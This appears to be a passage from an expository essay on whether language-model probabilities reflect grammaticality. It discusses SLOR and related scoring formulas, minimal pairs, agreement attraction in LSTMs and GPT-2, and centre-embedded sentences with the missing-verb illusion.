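The AUC depends on how much an error lowers a sentence's probability compared with how much the probabilities of messages vary. If an error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable, a grammatical sentence scores below an ungrammatical one only when its message is more than a thousand times rarer. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of message probabilities follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 3, the AUC is about 0.76. If it is 6, the AUC is only about 0.64, although an error still lowers a sentence's probability by the same factor. The AUC can fall below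 0.5 if the ungrammatical sentences happen to express more common messages.

A model that has learned grammar well can therefore still have a low AUC. We would also expect a low AUC from a model that has learned no grammar, so a low AUC is not evidence that a model has learned any. The evidence that these models have learned something about grammar comes from the pairs.

### Correcting for length and rare words

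Length and word frequency cause much of the variation that makes sorting difficult, and researchers have tried to remove their effects. The simplest correction divides a sentence's log probability by n, its number of tokens:

mean log probability = log P(s) / n

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012, also corrects for word frequency:

SLOR = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / n

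Here Pᵤ(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the sentence's words or tokens, regardless of order and context. SLOR is high when the words are much more probable in this sentence than they are overall.

Lau and colleagues give the example of "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which sound about equally good although "yak" is a much rarer word. The table adds an ungrammatical sentence and uses invented base-10 log probabilities.

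| | log P(s) | Mean log probability | log Pᵤ(s) | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −7 | −1.75 | −12 | 1.25 |
| I saw a yak | −10 | −2.5 | −15 | 1.25 |
| I saw cat a | −9 | −2.25 | −12 | 0.75 |

Raw probability ranks "I saw cat a" above the sentence about the yak. Mean log probability does the same, because all three sentences have four words. SLOR gives the two grammatical sentences the same score and the ungrammatical one a lower score. It can also help within minimal pairs when the two sentences contain words of different frequency, and *BLiMP-RO* uses it for that purpose.

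Any cut-off on raw probability admits only a finite number of sentences. Dividing log probability by sentence length also avoids this problem, because the mean log probability does not keep falling as a sentence gets longer, so infinitely many sentences can pass.

Lau and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings. To get sentences of varying quality, they took 500 from the British National Corpus and translated each one into four other languages and back into English with Google Translate. They did the same with sentences from Wikipedia in several languages. The table shows how closely the scores of a recurrent neural network, trained on about 100 million words, correlated with the average human rating. The last column shows how closely a single person's rating correlated with the average of everyone else's.

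| Sentences | Log probability | Mean log probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

SLOR did better than the other two scores in all four sets, and in German it came fairly close to a single person's performance. Lau and colleagues concluded that knowledge of grammar could itself be probabilistic, with no underlying division into grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They did not rule out the traditional view, in which a yes-or-no grammar combines with limits on memory and attention to produce graded ratings. But nobody had yet worked out that view in enough detail to predict the ratings.

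Sprouse and colleagues replied that errors from machine translation may not include the contrasts that linguists care about. They tested SLOR on 300 sentence types from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 230 from David Adger's syntax textbook, using trigram models and a recurrent network. The scores accounted for 13% to 15% of the variation in people's ratings of the journal sentences and 27% to 31% for the textbook sentences.

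They then turned each model into a yes-or-no grammar by trying 100 cut-offs on its SLOR scores and keeping the one that best matched the ratings. Even with the best cut-off, the models accounted for only 14% to 18% of the variation in ratings for the journal sentences and 26% to 29% for the textbook sentences. The linguists' own labels, which mark each sentence as good or bad, accounted for 61% and 75%. This comparison favours the labels, because linguists had assigned them partly by judging how the sentences sounded. Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and treat the journal figure as an upper limit on what a complete yes-or-no grammar could achieve. But the gap is large, which suggests that people's ratings fall into two groups that the models' scores mostly fail to separate.

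These were small models by today's standards, and SLOR may not suit larger ones. It assumes that word frequency affects every model's probabilities equally. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced this assumption with two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

score = (log P(s) − β × log Pᵤ(s) + γ) / n

The formula equals SLOR when β is 1 and γ is 0. Tjuatja and colleagues instead chose the values that best predicted people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. They tested the formula on sentences they had not used to choose the values, with models ranging from 14 million to 30 billion parameters.

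The best value of β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR corrects too much for word frequency and scores sentences with rare words too high. The best value of γ was always positive, so dividing by length favours long sentences too much. Larger models generally needed less correction for frequency because they are better at predicting rare words from context. For example, the name of a chemical is rare in English as a whole but not in an article about that chemical.

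The new formula raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 compared with SLOR. For the models that gained most, this closed 46% of the gap to 0.86, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the human group. These figures imply that the correlation rose from about 0.49 to 0.66. A better formula can therefore match human ratings considerably better using the same probabilities, so SLOR's low correlations are partly due to the formula itself.

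Even so, a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in ratings unexplained. None of these formulas corrects for how common the message is, beyond the frequency of its individual words. A sentence about cold laptops can use only common words and still describe something people rarely talk about.

### Errors and nonsense can be equally surprising

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether ungrammatical sentences stand out from sentences that are strange in other ways. In their 2026 revision, they took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and gave each four alternative endings. They then measured how much each ending raised the sentence's total surprisal in eight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

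If surprisal tracks grammaticality, they reasoned, reversing the last two words should raise it the most.

| Type of ending | Example | Increase in surprisal, compared with reversed word order |
|---|---|---|
| Less common | cold beer | Smaller in all eight models |
| Reversed word order | water cold | |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears | No significant difference in seven models, larger in one |
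| Semantically odd | cold laptops | Larger in all eight models |

After adjusting for the frequency and length of the final nouns, they found no significant increase in surprisal for the less common endings in any model. Each of the other three types raised surprisal by at least 7.8 units more than the less common endings did. The semantically odd endings raised it by 2.3 to 4.7 units more than the ungrammatical ones, depending on the model, and the values for all three types overlapped heavily, so the ungrammatical endings did not stand out.

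Leivada and colleagues conclude that ungrammaticality has no "unique surprisal signature", and that probabilities are not a reliable stand-in for grammaticality. They compare surprisal to a look of disgust at a meal. Too much salt can cause that look, but so can too much oregano, so we can't tell from the look alone that the food is too salty.

This is a good argument against inferring that a sentence is ungrammatical from high surprisal alone. Hu and colleagues would agree, since in their account a rare message can lower a sentence's probability more than an error does. Their account doesn't imply that "water cold" should be more surprising than "cold laptops", because people hardly ever write about craving a glass of laptops.

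The argument is much weaker against minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ only in the feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. Someone who builds a minimal pair already knows which sentence is ungrammatical, and uses the probabilities only to find out whether the model responds to the difference. If the model consistently gives the ungrammatical sentence a lower probability, then it does respond to that difference, even though other changes could have lowered the probability too.

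"A glass of cold water" and "a glass of water cold" are close to such a pair, since they have the same words and intended meaning. All eight models assigned much higher surprisal to the reversed order on average, which adds to the evidence that models respond to this kind of error. "Cold water" and "cold laptops" differ in meaning, so comparing them does not measure that response.

Leivada and colleagues have a better objection to what people infer from success on pairs. They suggest that a model may give "water cold" a low probability only because that pattern was rare in its training data, without having learned any rule about where adjectives go. Success on a single pair cannot rule this out. The results with rare words make it less likely that models rely on memorized word combinations, but they leave open whether a model has learned a rule or only very general information about which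 patterns are common.

The experiment has some limits, two of which Leivada and colleagues point out. It includes only one kind of grammatical error, and other kinds might raise surprisal by more or less. The models were also trained on text in several languages, and adjectives normally follow nouns in Spanish, so "water cold" might have had a lower surprisal than it would in a model trained only on English. Three of the eight models were trained to follow instructions, which can distort sentence probabilities, but base models such as Mistral 7B showed the same overall pattern.

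### Do people need a second sentence?

An English speaker can tell that something is wrong with "The a dog saw" without comparing it to "The dog saw a cat". Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued in 2024 that a model differs from people in an important way if it can tell good sentences from bad ones only through such comparisons. They said that if probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off probability should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

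Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit what it tests. Language models are built to predict text, and a model whose probabilities perfectly separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences would predict text badly.

Linguists also compare sentences when they test people. According to Sprouse and colleagues, experiments in syntax usually compare sentences that differ only in the property of interest, because individual ratings also depend on meaning, length and difficulty. Participants often rate one sentence at a time, and the researcher compares the ratings afterwards. A language model likewise assigns a probability to each sentence separately, so using minimal pairs does not imply that the model needs extra help.

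Still, the objection identifies a real difference. When people rated the sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* one at a time, a simple division into good and bad accounted for 61% of the variation in their ratings. They had evidently discounted much of what makes a sentence improbable without making it ungrammatical. No formula has yet corrected a model's probabilities for these factors nearly as well. Cut-offs also cause difficulty with other kinds of score. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* found that applying a fixed cut-off to a probe's score generally gave worse results than comparing probabilities within pairs.

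The lack of a cut-off therefore shows only that a sentence's probability is not a judgement of its grammaticality.

High accuracy on minimal pairs does not answer Katzir's charge, because most benchmark pairs contain neither a likely error nor an unlikely but correct sentence. "Victoria finds this book" is correct and is also what people would write. Frank would choose it over "Victoria finds these book", as would Rita, the marker who knows only the rules. To tell Frank and Rita apart, we need pairs in which writers are strongly tempted to make the error.

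## Do models prefer a common agreement error to the correct form?

In agreement attraction, a verb agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject. After "The key to the cabinets", the correct verb is "is", but people choose "are" often enough that psychologists have studied the error for decades. Some older language models gave the wrong verb the higher probability in sentences like this. GPT-2 and later models usually favour the correct verb, although the plural noun reduces the difference in probability. But people also choose the correct verb far more often than the wrong one, so a model that favours "is" may have learned the rule or only which verb people usually write.

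### How people make the error

Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller documented agreement attraction in *Broken Agreement* (1991) by asking people to complete sentences. In experiments of this type, participants repeat an opening such as "The key to the cabinets" and finish the sentence in their own words. The experimenters note whether the verb is singular or plural, then compare the error rate with the rate for "The key to the cabinet". Both openings have the same singular subject, so the plural "cabinets" must cause any extra errors.

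When a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb, people still usually choose the right verb form. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) compares language models with people in six earlier experiments. In one of these (Bock and Cutting, 1992), people made errors less than 15% of the time in every condition. In another (Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol, 2002), error rates ranged from about 1.3% to 9.6%.

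A plural noun between the subject and the verb causes more agreement errors than a singular one, so people make more errors after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The keys to the cabinet". Sentence structure matters too. In "The threat to the presidents of the company", "company" is closer to the verb in word order, but "presidents" is closer in the structure, because "of the company" is part of the phrase about the presidents. Franck and colleagues found that the noun in the position of "presidents" had the stronger effect, so people do more than match the verb to the last noun they heard.

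Readers overlook the same error that speakers make. Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009) showed people sentences one word at a time and measured how long they took to press a key for the next word. An ungrammatical verb normally slows readers down, but it slows them less when a plural noun comes before it. For example, they get past "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty". The plural noun has little or no effect on how quickly they read a correct verb.

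Wagers and colleagues concluded from this asymmetry that the confusion arises at the verb, when readers search their memory for its subject. If "cabinets" had made readers misremember the subject as plural before they reached the verb, they should have trouble with a correct "was" as often as they overlook an incorrect "were", but they don't. "Were" needs a plural subject, and "cabinets" partly fits, while "was" needs a singular one, and "key" fits completely.

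### Older models did prefer the error

In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network that reads a text one word at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-length list of numbers. They gave the networks the openings of Wikipedia sentences and checked whether they predicted the right form of the verb. In some of these openings, a noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject. They concluded that training networks only to predict words in ordinary text was not enough for them to learn agreement.

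Gulordava and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 with a better-trained LSTM. They also replaced the content words in real sentences with random ones, producing nonsense like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The network could still handle agreement without help from the meaning of the sentences.

Also in 2018, Marvin and Linzen, in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built about 350,000 minimal pairs from templates. The simplest pairs were like "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". A model that predicted each word from the previous four got 79% of these right. Some combinations of subject and verb never appeared in its 90 million words of training text, and for those it gave a higher probability to the more frequent form of the verb. An LSTM trained on the same text got 94% right, but it did much worse than people on harder constructions, in which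 other words separate the subject from its verb.

A model can also get better at predicting text without getting better at agreement. Marvin and Linzen describe a 2018 study by Tran and colleagues that compared an LSTM with an early transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. The transformer predicted text slightly better but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences. These sentences are too rare to affect average surprisal much.

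To compare models with people directly, Arehalli and Linzen converted probabilities into error rates. They took the probabilities of "is" and "are" after an opening and ignored all other words. For a singular subject, the error rate is then:

error rate = P(are) / (P(is) + P(are))

LSTMs trained on about 81 million words from Wikipedia and *The Wall Street Journal* did prefer a common agreement error to the correct form. Their error rates were routinely above 50% when a noun that differed in number from the subject came before the verb.

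Writers for Wikipedia and *The Wall Street Journal* almost certainly get such verbs right more than half the time, so a model that had learned their habits accurately would have preferred "is". The LSTMs seem to have preferred "are" because they had learned a cruder pattern. In sentences like the one about the presidents of the company, the noun closest to the verb in the string affected them most, whereas Franck and colleagues found the reverse in people. These networks had learned agreement badly, and more accurate estimates of what writers are likely to write would have made them more correct.

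### GPT-2 and later models

GPT-2 made far fewer errors. On the sentences from Bock and Cutting, Arehalli and Linzen found error rates between 1.2% and 7.7%, similar to or lower than people's. On the sentences about the presidents, the rates were 1.9% to 9.2%, and the noun closer to the verb in the sentence's structure had the stronger effect, as in people. GPT-2 therefore seems sensitive to how the phrases fit together as well as to which noun comes last.

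GPT-2's errors did not always follow the human pattern, though. People make more errors after "The demo tape from the popular rock singers" than after "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", but it showed no clear difference. People also use more plural verbs after "The gang on the motorcycles" than after "The gang near the motorcycles", probably because "on" suggests separate people on separate motorcycles. GPT-2 did not show this effect either.

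Ryu and Lewis suggested in 2021 that attraction in transformers comes from attention, the mechanism that combines information from earlier words. On this view, "cabinets" interferes with "key" because the two nouns are similar, much as similar items interfere with each other in human memory.

Another way to measure attraction is by the surprisal of the wrong verb. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) uses this measure, where a lower surprisal for "are" in "The key to the cabinets are rusty" indicates stronger attraction. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) applied it to eleven base models from four families, with about 120 million to 4 billion parameters. They used 192 sentences from Wagers and colleagues, such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed", with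 singular and plural versions of both nouns and the verb.

They measured surprisal in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. The table shows how much more surprising the wrong verb was than the right one, averaged over the models. The last column gives an approximate error rate, calculated from this difference with the formula above.

| Opening | Wrong verb | Extra surprisal | Implied error rate |
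|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster | were | 7.2 bits | 0.7% |
| The slogan on the posters | were | 4.9 bits | 3.2% |
| The slogans on the posters | was | 5.6 bits | 2.0% |
| The slogans on the poster | was | 5.3 bits | 2.6% |

On average, the plural "posters" makes the error about five times as likely, but the correct "was" remains about 30 times as probable as "were". Individual sentences may differ. Like people, the models are affected less by a singular noun, and "poster" after "slogans" has only a small effect.

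Like human readers, the models showed attraction for ungrammatical verbs but almost none for grammatical ones. Arehalli and Linzen found a weaker version of this asymmetry in their LSTMs, and suggest that Wagers and colleagues' explanation for people might also apply to the networks. But the arithmetic of surprisal can produce the asymmetry by itself. Suppose a plural noun raises the probability of "were" from 1% to 5% and lowers that of "was" from 99% to 95%. The surprisal of "were" falls by 2.3 bits, while that of "was" rises by only 0.06 bits. Any model that moves a little probability from a very likely verb to a very unlikely one will show this pattern, even if nothing inside it resembles a search through memory.

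### Do larger models make the error less than people?

In their 2026 study, von der Malsburg and Padó found that larger models generally gave ungrammatical verbs lower probabilities. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 1.4 bits to the surprisal of an ungrammatical verb, making it about 2.6 times less probable. They found no other effect of size, and so no sign that the distracting noun affected larger models less. A larger model would therefore make fewer errors, but a distracting plural noun would still multiply its error rate by about the same factor.

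The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are far larger. Von der Malsburg and Padó chose mid-sized models because earlier work had found that such models predict human reading times better than smaller or larger ones. If the trend continues, the strongest models should almost never favour the wrong verb in sentences like these, but the study did not test that.

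Oh and Linzen (2026) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that transformers make far fewer attraction errors than people do. They link this to the models' short-term memory. A transformer can access its representations of every earlier word in its context window, and these do not fade with time, while human readers gradually forget what they have read. Because "key" remains fully available to the model, "cabinets" should cause less confusion.

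They cite Arehalli and Linzen, whose model error rates come only from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Those results are also more mixed than "far fewer" implies, because GPT-2 and people had almost the same range of error rates on the sentences about the presidents. Differences in the task could explain some of the gap on other sentences. People had to complete sentences on the spot, while GPT-2 learned from written text, much of which had been written by people with time to correct it. A model that copied careful writing would make fewer errors than people in a laboratory even if its memory were no better than theirs.

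Models also fail to reproduce some errors that people make. Wagers and colleagues tested sentences such as "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will probably win a Grammy". Here "praise" should be "praises", because its subject is "reviewer". The plural "musicians" comes before the subject instead of between the subject and the verb. Readers showed the same pattern as with the keys and cabinets. GPT-2 showed no significant attraction overall, although Arehalli and Linzen found some when they looked only at sentences with a singular subject. In von der Malsburg and Padó's tests of this construction, the models disagreed with one another, and none reproduced the human pattern.

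This makes it hard to treat attraction in models as a copy of attraction in people. The two match fairly well when the distracting noun sits between the subject and the verb, but a model that relied too much on nearby words would also make errors there.

### The error comes and goes during training

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested agreement in small models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at many points during training. They used ten versions of each size, which started from different random settings. A model passed an item if it gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

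At first, the models nearly always favoured "is" over "are", whatever the subject, because "is" is the more frequent word, so they got "The athlete near the bikes is" right only by accident. Between about 128 and 512 steps into training, they began to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects followed by plural nouns, as in "The athletes near the bikes are", but fell sharply for singular subjects followed by plural nouns, where the models started to make the attraction error. After that, accuracy improved for every type of sentence until the end of training.

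With other verbs, the models went through the same stages in reverse. They first preferred "admire" to "admires", because the form without "s" is more common, and then made errors when a singular noun followed a plural subject. In each case, average accuracy changed much more smoothly than accuracy on the separate types of sentence, so the average would not have shown the stages.

Copying errors from the training text cannot explain why the error appears and then fades, since agreement errors in the text did not become more common and then less common. A more likely explanation is that the models learned simple patterns before complicated ones. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models may first learn how frequent single words are, then pairs of words, then longer sequences. They leave open whether the models later learn a general rule or only longer and longer patterns.

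A model may therefore prefer "are" because it has accurately learned that people sometimes write it, or because it has not yet learned to find the subject. Katzir's charge that models mistake what is likely for what is correct fits the first cause much better than the second. The high error rates of the old LSTMs and the temporary errors in training are evidence for the second.

### The duck and the horses

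Katzir (2023) asked ChatGPT whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". The subject is the singular "duck", so only "destroys" is grammatical, but ChatGPT chose "are". Katzir takes this to illustrate that language models generally prefer a likely but ungrammatical continuation to an unlikely but grammatical one.

The two words differ in more than grammar. "Destroys" introduces an act of destruction by a little duck, which hardly anyone writes about, while "are" could introduce almost any description. Including "is" separates these two differences. Here are some invented probabilities for the next word:

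| Next word | Agrees with "duck" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| is | Yes | 0.02 |
| are | No | 0.001 |
| destroys | Yes | 0.000001 |

This model gives "are" 1,000 times the probability of "destroys". We can split that ratio into two parts:

P(are) / P(destroys) = [P(are) / P(is)] × [P(is) / P(destroys)] = 1/20 × 20,000 = 1,000

The first part compares two forms of the same verb, so it mostly reflects agreement, and it favours the correct form by 20 to 1. The second part compares two grammatical words, so it reflects what people tend to write about ducks, and it favours "is" by 20,000 to 1. Because the second part is so much larger, this model gives "are" a higher probability than "destroys", even though agreement strongly affects its predictions.

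To test whether a model's probabilities respond to agreement, we should compare "are" with "is", which keeps the message almost the same. A model that consistently gives a higher probability to "is" after singular subjects and to "are" after plural ones, whatever nouns come in between, has learned something about agreement. Comparing "are" with "destroys" can't show whether a model has learned this. A model that hadn't learned agreement would give "are" the higher probability because it is common, and a model that had learned it very well would do the same if it predicted text well.

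Katzir could reply that a person who knows English can ignore how strange a destructive duck would be and see that only "destroys" is grammatical, and that a judge of grammar should be able to do the same. This is a reasonable demand, but a model that predicts text well cannot meet it through its next-word probabilities.

ChatGPT did get a question, which makes its choice more telling than a probability would be. But the question asked for the better word, and a person might also call "are" better if they took the question to be about sense and overlooked the subject. ChatGPT's explanation has elements of both mistakes. It objected that "destroys" brought in a sudden act of violence, and it also said that "are" could describe the horses, which suggests that it had the wrong subject. The example is therefore some evidence of an agreement error by an early ChatGPT, but it can't tell us how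 much of the choice came from grammar and how much from the strange message. Asking the same question about "is" and "are" would have helped. (Answers to direct questions raise problems of their own, which the section after next takes up.)

### The rusted key

Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox use a more extreme contrast in *The Science of Language in the Era of Generative AI* (2025). The incorrect sentence is "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The correct one, about a key that would not go into the keyhole, begins "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted".

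The sentence about the table has an agreement error, but it is shorter and its message is more ordinary than that of the correct sentence about the rusted key.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* cites this pair to show that models do not always give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities. But it reports that GPT-2 gave the correct sentence 146 trillion times the probability of the incorrect one, which would show the model strongly favouring the correct sentence. The paper almost certainly has the ratio the wrong way round.

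The incorrect sentence is more probable largely because it is shorter. Both sentences begin with the same five words, after which the incorrect one has four more words and the correct one has thirteen. A ratio of 146 trillion is about 2⁴⁷, or 47 bits of surprisal. Arehalli and Linzen's figure for GPT-2 on *Wall Street Journal* text works out to an average of about 6 bits per token. At that rate, nine extra words would add about 54 bits to the longer sentence. The agreement error would offset a few of those bits by making the shorter sentence less probable, which leaves a difference close to 47 bits.

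For GPT-2 to favour the correct sentence by 47 bits, the words "are on the table" would need a total surprisal of more than 47 bits. This is hard to believe, because "on the table" is a common phrase and wrong verbs in sentences like these have surprisals of around 10 bits.

Read in the correct direction, the figure illustrates how an incorrect sentence can be vastly more probable than a correct one. But it shows almost nothing about agreement, because length alone can account for it. If we changed "are" to "is", both sentences would be correct, and the one about the table would still be far more probable than the one about the rusted key.

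Futrell gives a much closer comparison. GPT-2 assigned "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". This small ratio probably understates how well GPT-2 has learned agreement. The one-letter difference is in the subject instead of the verb, so one sentence suggests a message about several keys and the other a message about a single key. If "The key" is three times as probable as "The keys" at the start of a sentence, for instance, the rest of the correct sentence must be nearly ten times as probable as the rest of the incorrect one to produce an overall ratio of 3.25. As with GPT-2's moons, a common noun phrase can partly offset the drop in probability caused by an error.

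### What should an accurate model do?

Suppose people write "are" 10% of the time after "The key to the cabinets" and 1% of the time after "The key to the cabinet", and write "is" the rest of the time. A well-calibrated model's probabilities would match these frequencies. Its surprisal for "are" would be 3.3 bits lower after "cabinets" than after "cabinet", so it would show clear agreement attraction. But it would still give "is" 9 times the probability of "are" after "cabinets", and 99 times after "cabinet".

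Some attraction is therefore a sign of good prediction, provided that people make the error in the model's training text. How often the model wrote "are" would depend on how a program used its probabilities. If the program always picked the more probable verb, the model would never make the mistake, and if it picked at random in proportion to the probabilities, the model would make it as often as people do.

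To find out whether a real model is well calibrated, we would need to know how often the error occurs in its training text. Arehalli and Linzen instead compared models with people in laboratory experiments, as did von der Malsburg and Padó. Suppose that people in an experiment make an error 10% of the time, the writers of a model's edited training text make it 0.5% of the time, and the model makes it 3% of the time. The model would make the error less often than the people in the experiment but six times as often as the writers, so the error rate in its training text would not explain most of its errors.

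The calibrated model also shows why comparing "is" with "are" is a weaker test of Katzir's charge than it first appears. Frank, who knows only how often people say things, would choose "is" because most people do. Rita, who knows only the rules, would also choose "is". Frank would give "are" some probability and Rita would give it none, but they would score the same on a test that checks only which verb is more probable.

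A minimal pair can separate correctness from likelihood only if people make the error more often than they use the correct form. A calibrated model should assign a higher probability to such an error, so a model that prefers the correct form is tracking something other than frequency or has failed to learn the frequencies.

Few agreement errors are more common than the correct form, partly because a form that most people use tends to stop counting as an error. Arehalli and Linzen describe a case in which the subject joins a singular and a plural noun with "or", as in "Can you ask Brenda if the boy or the girls". Speakers use both singular and plural verbs after such subjects, more often plural when the plural noun comes last, and English has no settled rule for choosing between them. A useful test would need a sentence that people usually get wrong but whose correct form they would recognise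 given time to work it out.

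## Do models accept deeply nested sentences that are correct but rare?

Most agreement errors are poor tests of whether a model can tell what is correct from what is common, because people get the verb right more often than wrong. Sentences with a clause inside a clause inside a clause are better tests. People can work out the correct form with pencil and paper, but they hardly ever write it, and they go wrong about half the time when they try to produce it. Results for models vary widely. GPT-2 picks the wrong verb in some nested sentences that practised readers can just about manage, while OpenAI's models from 2025 answer questions about nested sentences far better than people who have to answer quickly. But most of these experiments test agreement or understanding, rather than directly testing whether a model rates a complete nested sentence above a faulty one.

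### Building a nested sentence

To say which mouse we mean in "The mouse ran", we can put a clause after the noun, and we can then do the same for each new noun:

- The mouse ran.
- The mouse the cat chased ran.
- The mouse the cat the dog bit chased ran.
- The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran.

Katzir used the last of these in the January 2026 lecture. Each step adds a subject and a verb in the middle, so all the subjects come before all the verbs. A reader can match them by working outwards from the centre: the bee stung the dog, the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the mouse, and the mouse ran. The first subject goes with the last verb, and a sentence with n nested clauses has n + 1 subjects followed by n + 1 verbs.

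These sentences are hard because of their structure, not their content. "The bee stung the dog that bit the cat that chased the mouse that ran" describes the same events but is easy to follow, because no clause separates a subject from its verb. Most people can follow one centre-embedded clause, struggle with two and give up at three.

English lets a clause modify a noun, and that clause can contain a noun of its own. A grammar with this rule allows nesting to any depth unless we add a limit. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, point out that such a limit would not explain two facts about people's difficulty with nested sentences. First, the sentences get worse gradually with each added clause, whereas a limit would make them fine up to some depth and bad beyond it. Second, the difficulty depends on whether the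 innermost subject is a pronoun. "The mouse the cat I own chased ran" is easier than the version with the dog, although both have the same number of nested clauses.

George Miller and Noam Chomsky argued in 1963 that the grammar permits deeply nested sentences and that limited memory stops people from using them. In "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", a reader has to remember the mouse, the cat and the dog while waiting for three verbs, and then match them up in reverse order. Such sentences became a standard example of the difference between competence and performance.

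Deep nesting is also very rare in real language. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2007 paper by Fred Karlsson, which found that even single centre-embedding is fairly uncommon, and that multiple nesting is rare in writing and practically absent from speech. Training data therefore contains few examples, and getting them wrong hardly affects a language model's average surprisal.

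### The missing verb

Only one of these two sentences is grammatical:

- The manuscript that the author who the editor disliked sent in was dull.
- The manuscript that the author who the editor disliked was dull.

In the first sentence, the editor disliked the author, the author sent in the manuscript, and the manuscript was dull. The second lacks "sent in", so it has three subjects but only two verb phrases, and we never learn what the author did. Many readers don't notice the omission. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that English speakers rated doubly nested sentences with the middle verb phrase missing as no worse than complete ones. Psychologists call this the missing-verb illusion, or structural forgetting.

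The pair is useful because both sentences are meant to say the same thing, but the first is correct and improbable, while the second is incorrect and may be easier and more probable. Rita, the marker who knows only the rules, would count subjects and verbs and reject the second sentence. Frank, who knows only what people tend to say, has almost never seen anything like the first sentence, and the second might well sound more like ordinary English to him.

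*Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) presents a theory by Richard Futrell, Michael Hahn and their colleagues as the best current explanation. The theory is that readers remember the words of a sentence imperfectly. They are especially likely to lose short, common words, and they fill the gaps with whatever is usual in their language. Suppose a reader misremembers "that" as "by". The sentence then begins "The manuscript by the author who the editor disliked" and needs only two verb phrases, counting "disliked". The faulty sentence therefore seems complete to this reader, while the correct one seems to have an extra verb phrase.

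Shravan Vasishth and colleagues reported in 2010 that English speakers read the end of the faulty sentences faster than the end of the complete ones, while German speakers reading German did the opposite. Stefan Frank, Thijs Trompenaars and Vasishth found in 2016 that Dutch speakers reading Dutch did not show the illusion either, but that both Dutch and German speakers did when reading English. The same people can hardly have worse memories in English, so a fixed memory limit cannot be the whole cause. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, which gives readers far more practice with several verbs in a row than English does.

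The 2016 study also trained a small recurrent network on both Dutch and English sentences, and the network's predictions showed the same difference between the two languages. This is good evidence that the patterns of English can by themselves push a learner towards the incorrect sentence. Katzir's charge would lead us to expect this result, although the network was tiny compared with a modern language model.

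Comparing the total probabilities a modern model gives the two sentences about the manuscript could mislead, because the faulty sentence is two words shorter and would tend to be more probable for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare the surprisal of the full stop after "dull" in each sentence. If the model has tracked how many subjects need verbs, that surprisal should be much higher when a verb phrase is missing.

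### When writers usually make the mistake

In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) cite unpublished data from Gibson on how well people finish nested sentences. Nearly all the paid online participants wrote a grammatical ending for an opening like "The author who the editor", which needs two verb phrases. Only about 40% to 60% of endings were grammatical for "The manuscript that the author who the editor", which needs three. People make far fewer errors with simple agreement.

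This is a problem for the account of messages and errors, which assumes a roughly constant error rate. Hu and colleagues allowed for an exception at three levels of centre-embedding, but Gibson's data suggest that an exception is already needed at two.

Let ε be the chance of an error for one particular message, and r the share of those errors that consist of leaving out the middle verb phrase. Then:

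P(complete sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(message)

P(sentence with the verb missing) ≈ ε × r × P(message)

Dividing the second by the first cancels the probability of the message and leaves ε × r / (1 − ε). The table's values for r are invented. Its values for ε are the 1% from the earlier numerical example and, for comparison, rates closer to those in Gibson's data.

| | Error rate (ε) | Share of this error (r) | Faulty sentence relative to correct one |
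|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 1% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Doubly nested sentence | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Doubly nested sentence | 60% | 80% | 1.2 |

In the last row, the faulty sentence is more probable than the correct one, even though both express the same message. If a model preferred the faulty sentence, we could not tell whether it had learned this distribution perfectly or had learned no rule about nesting.

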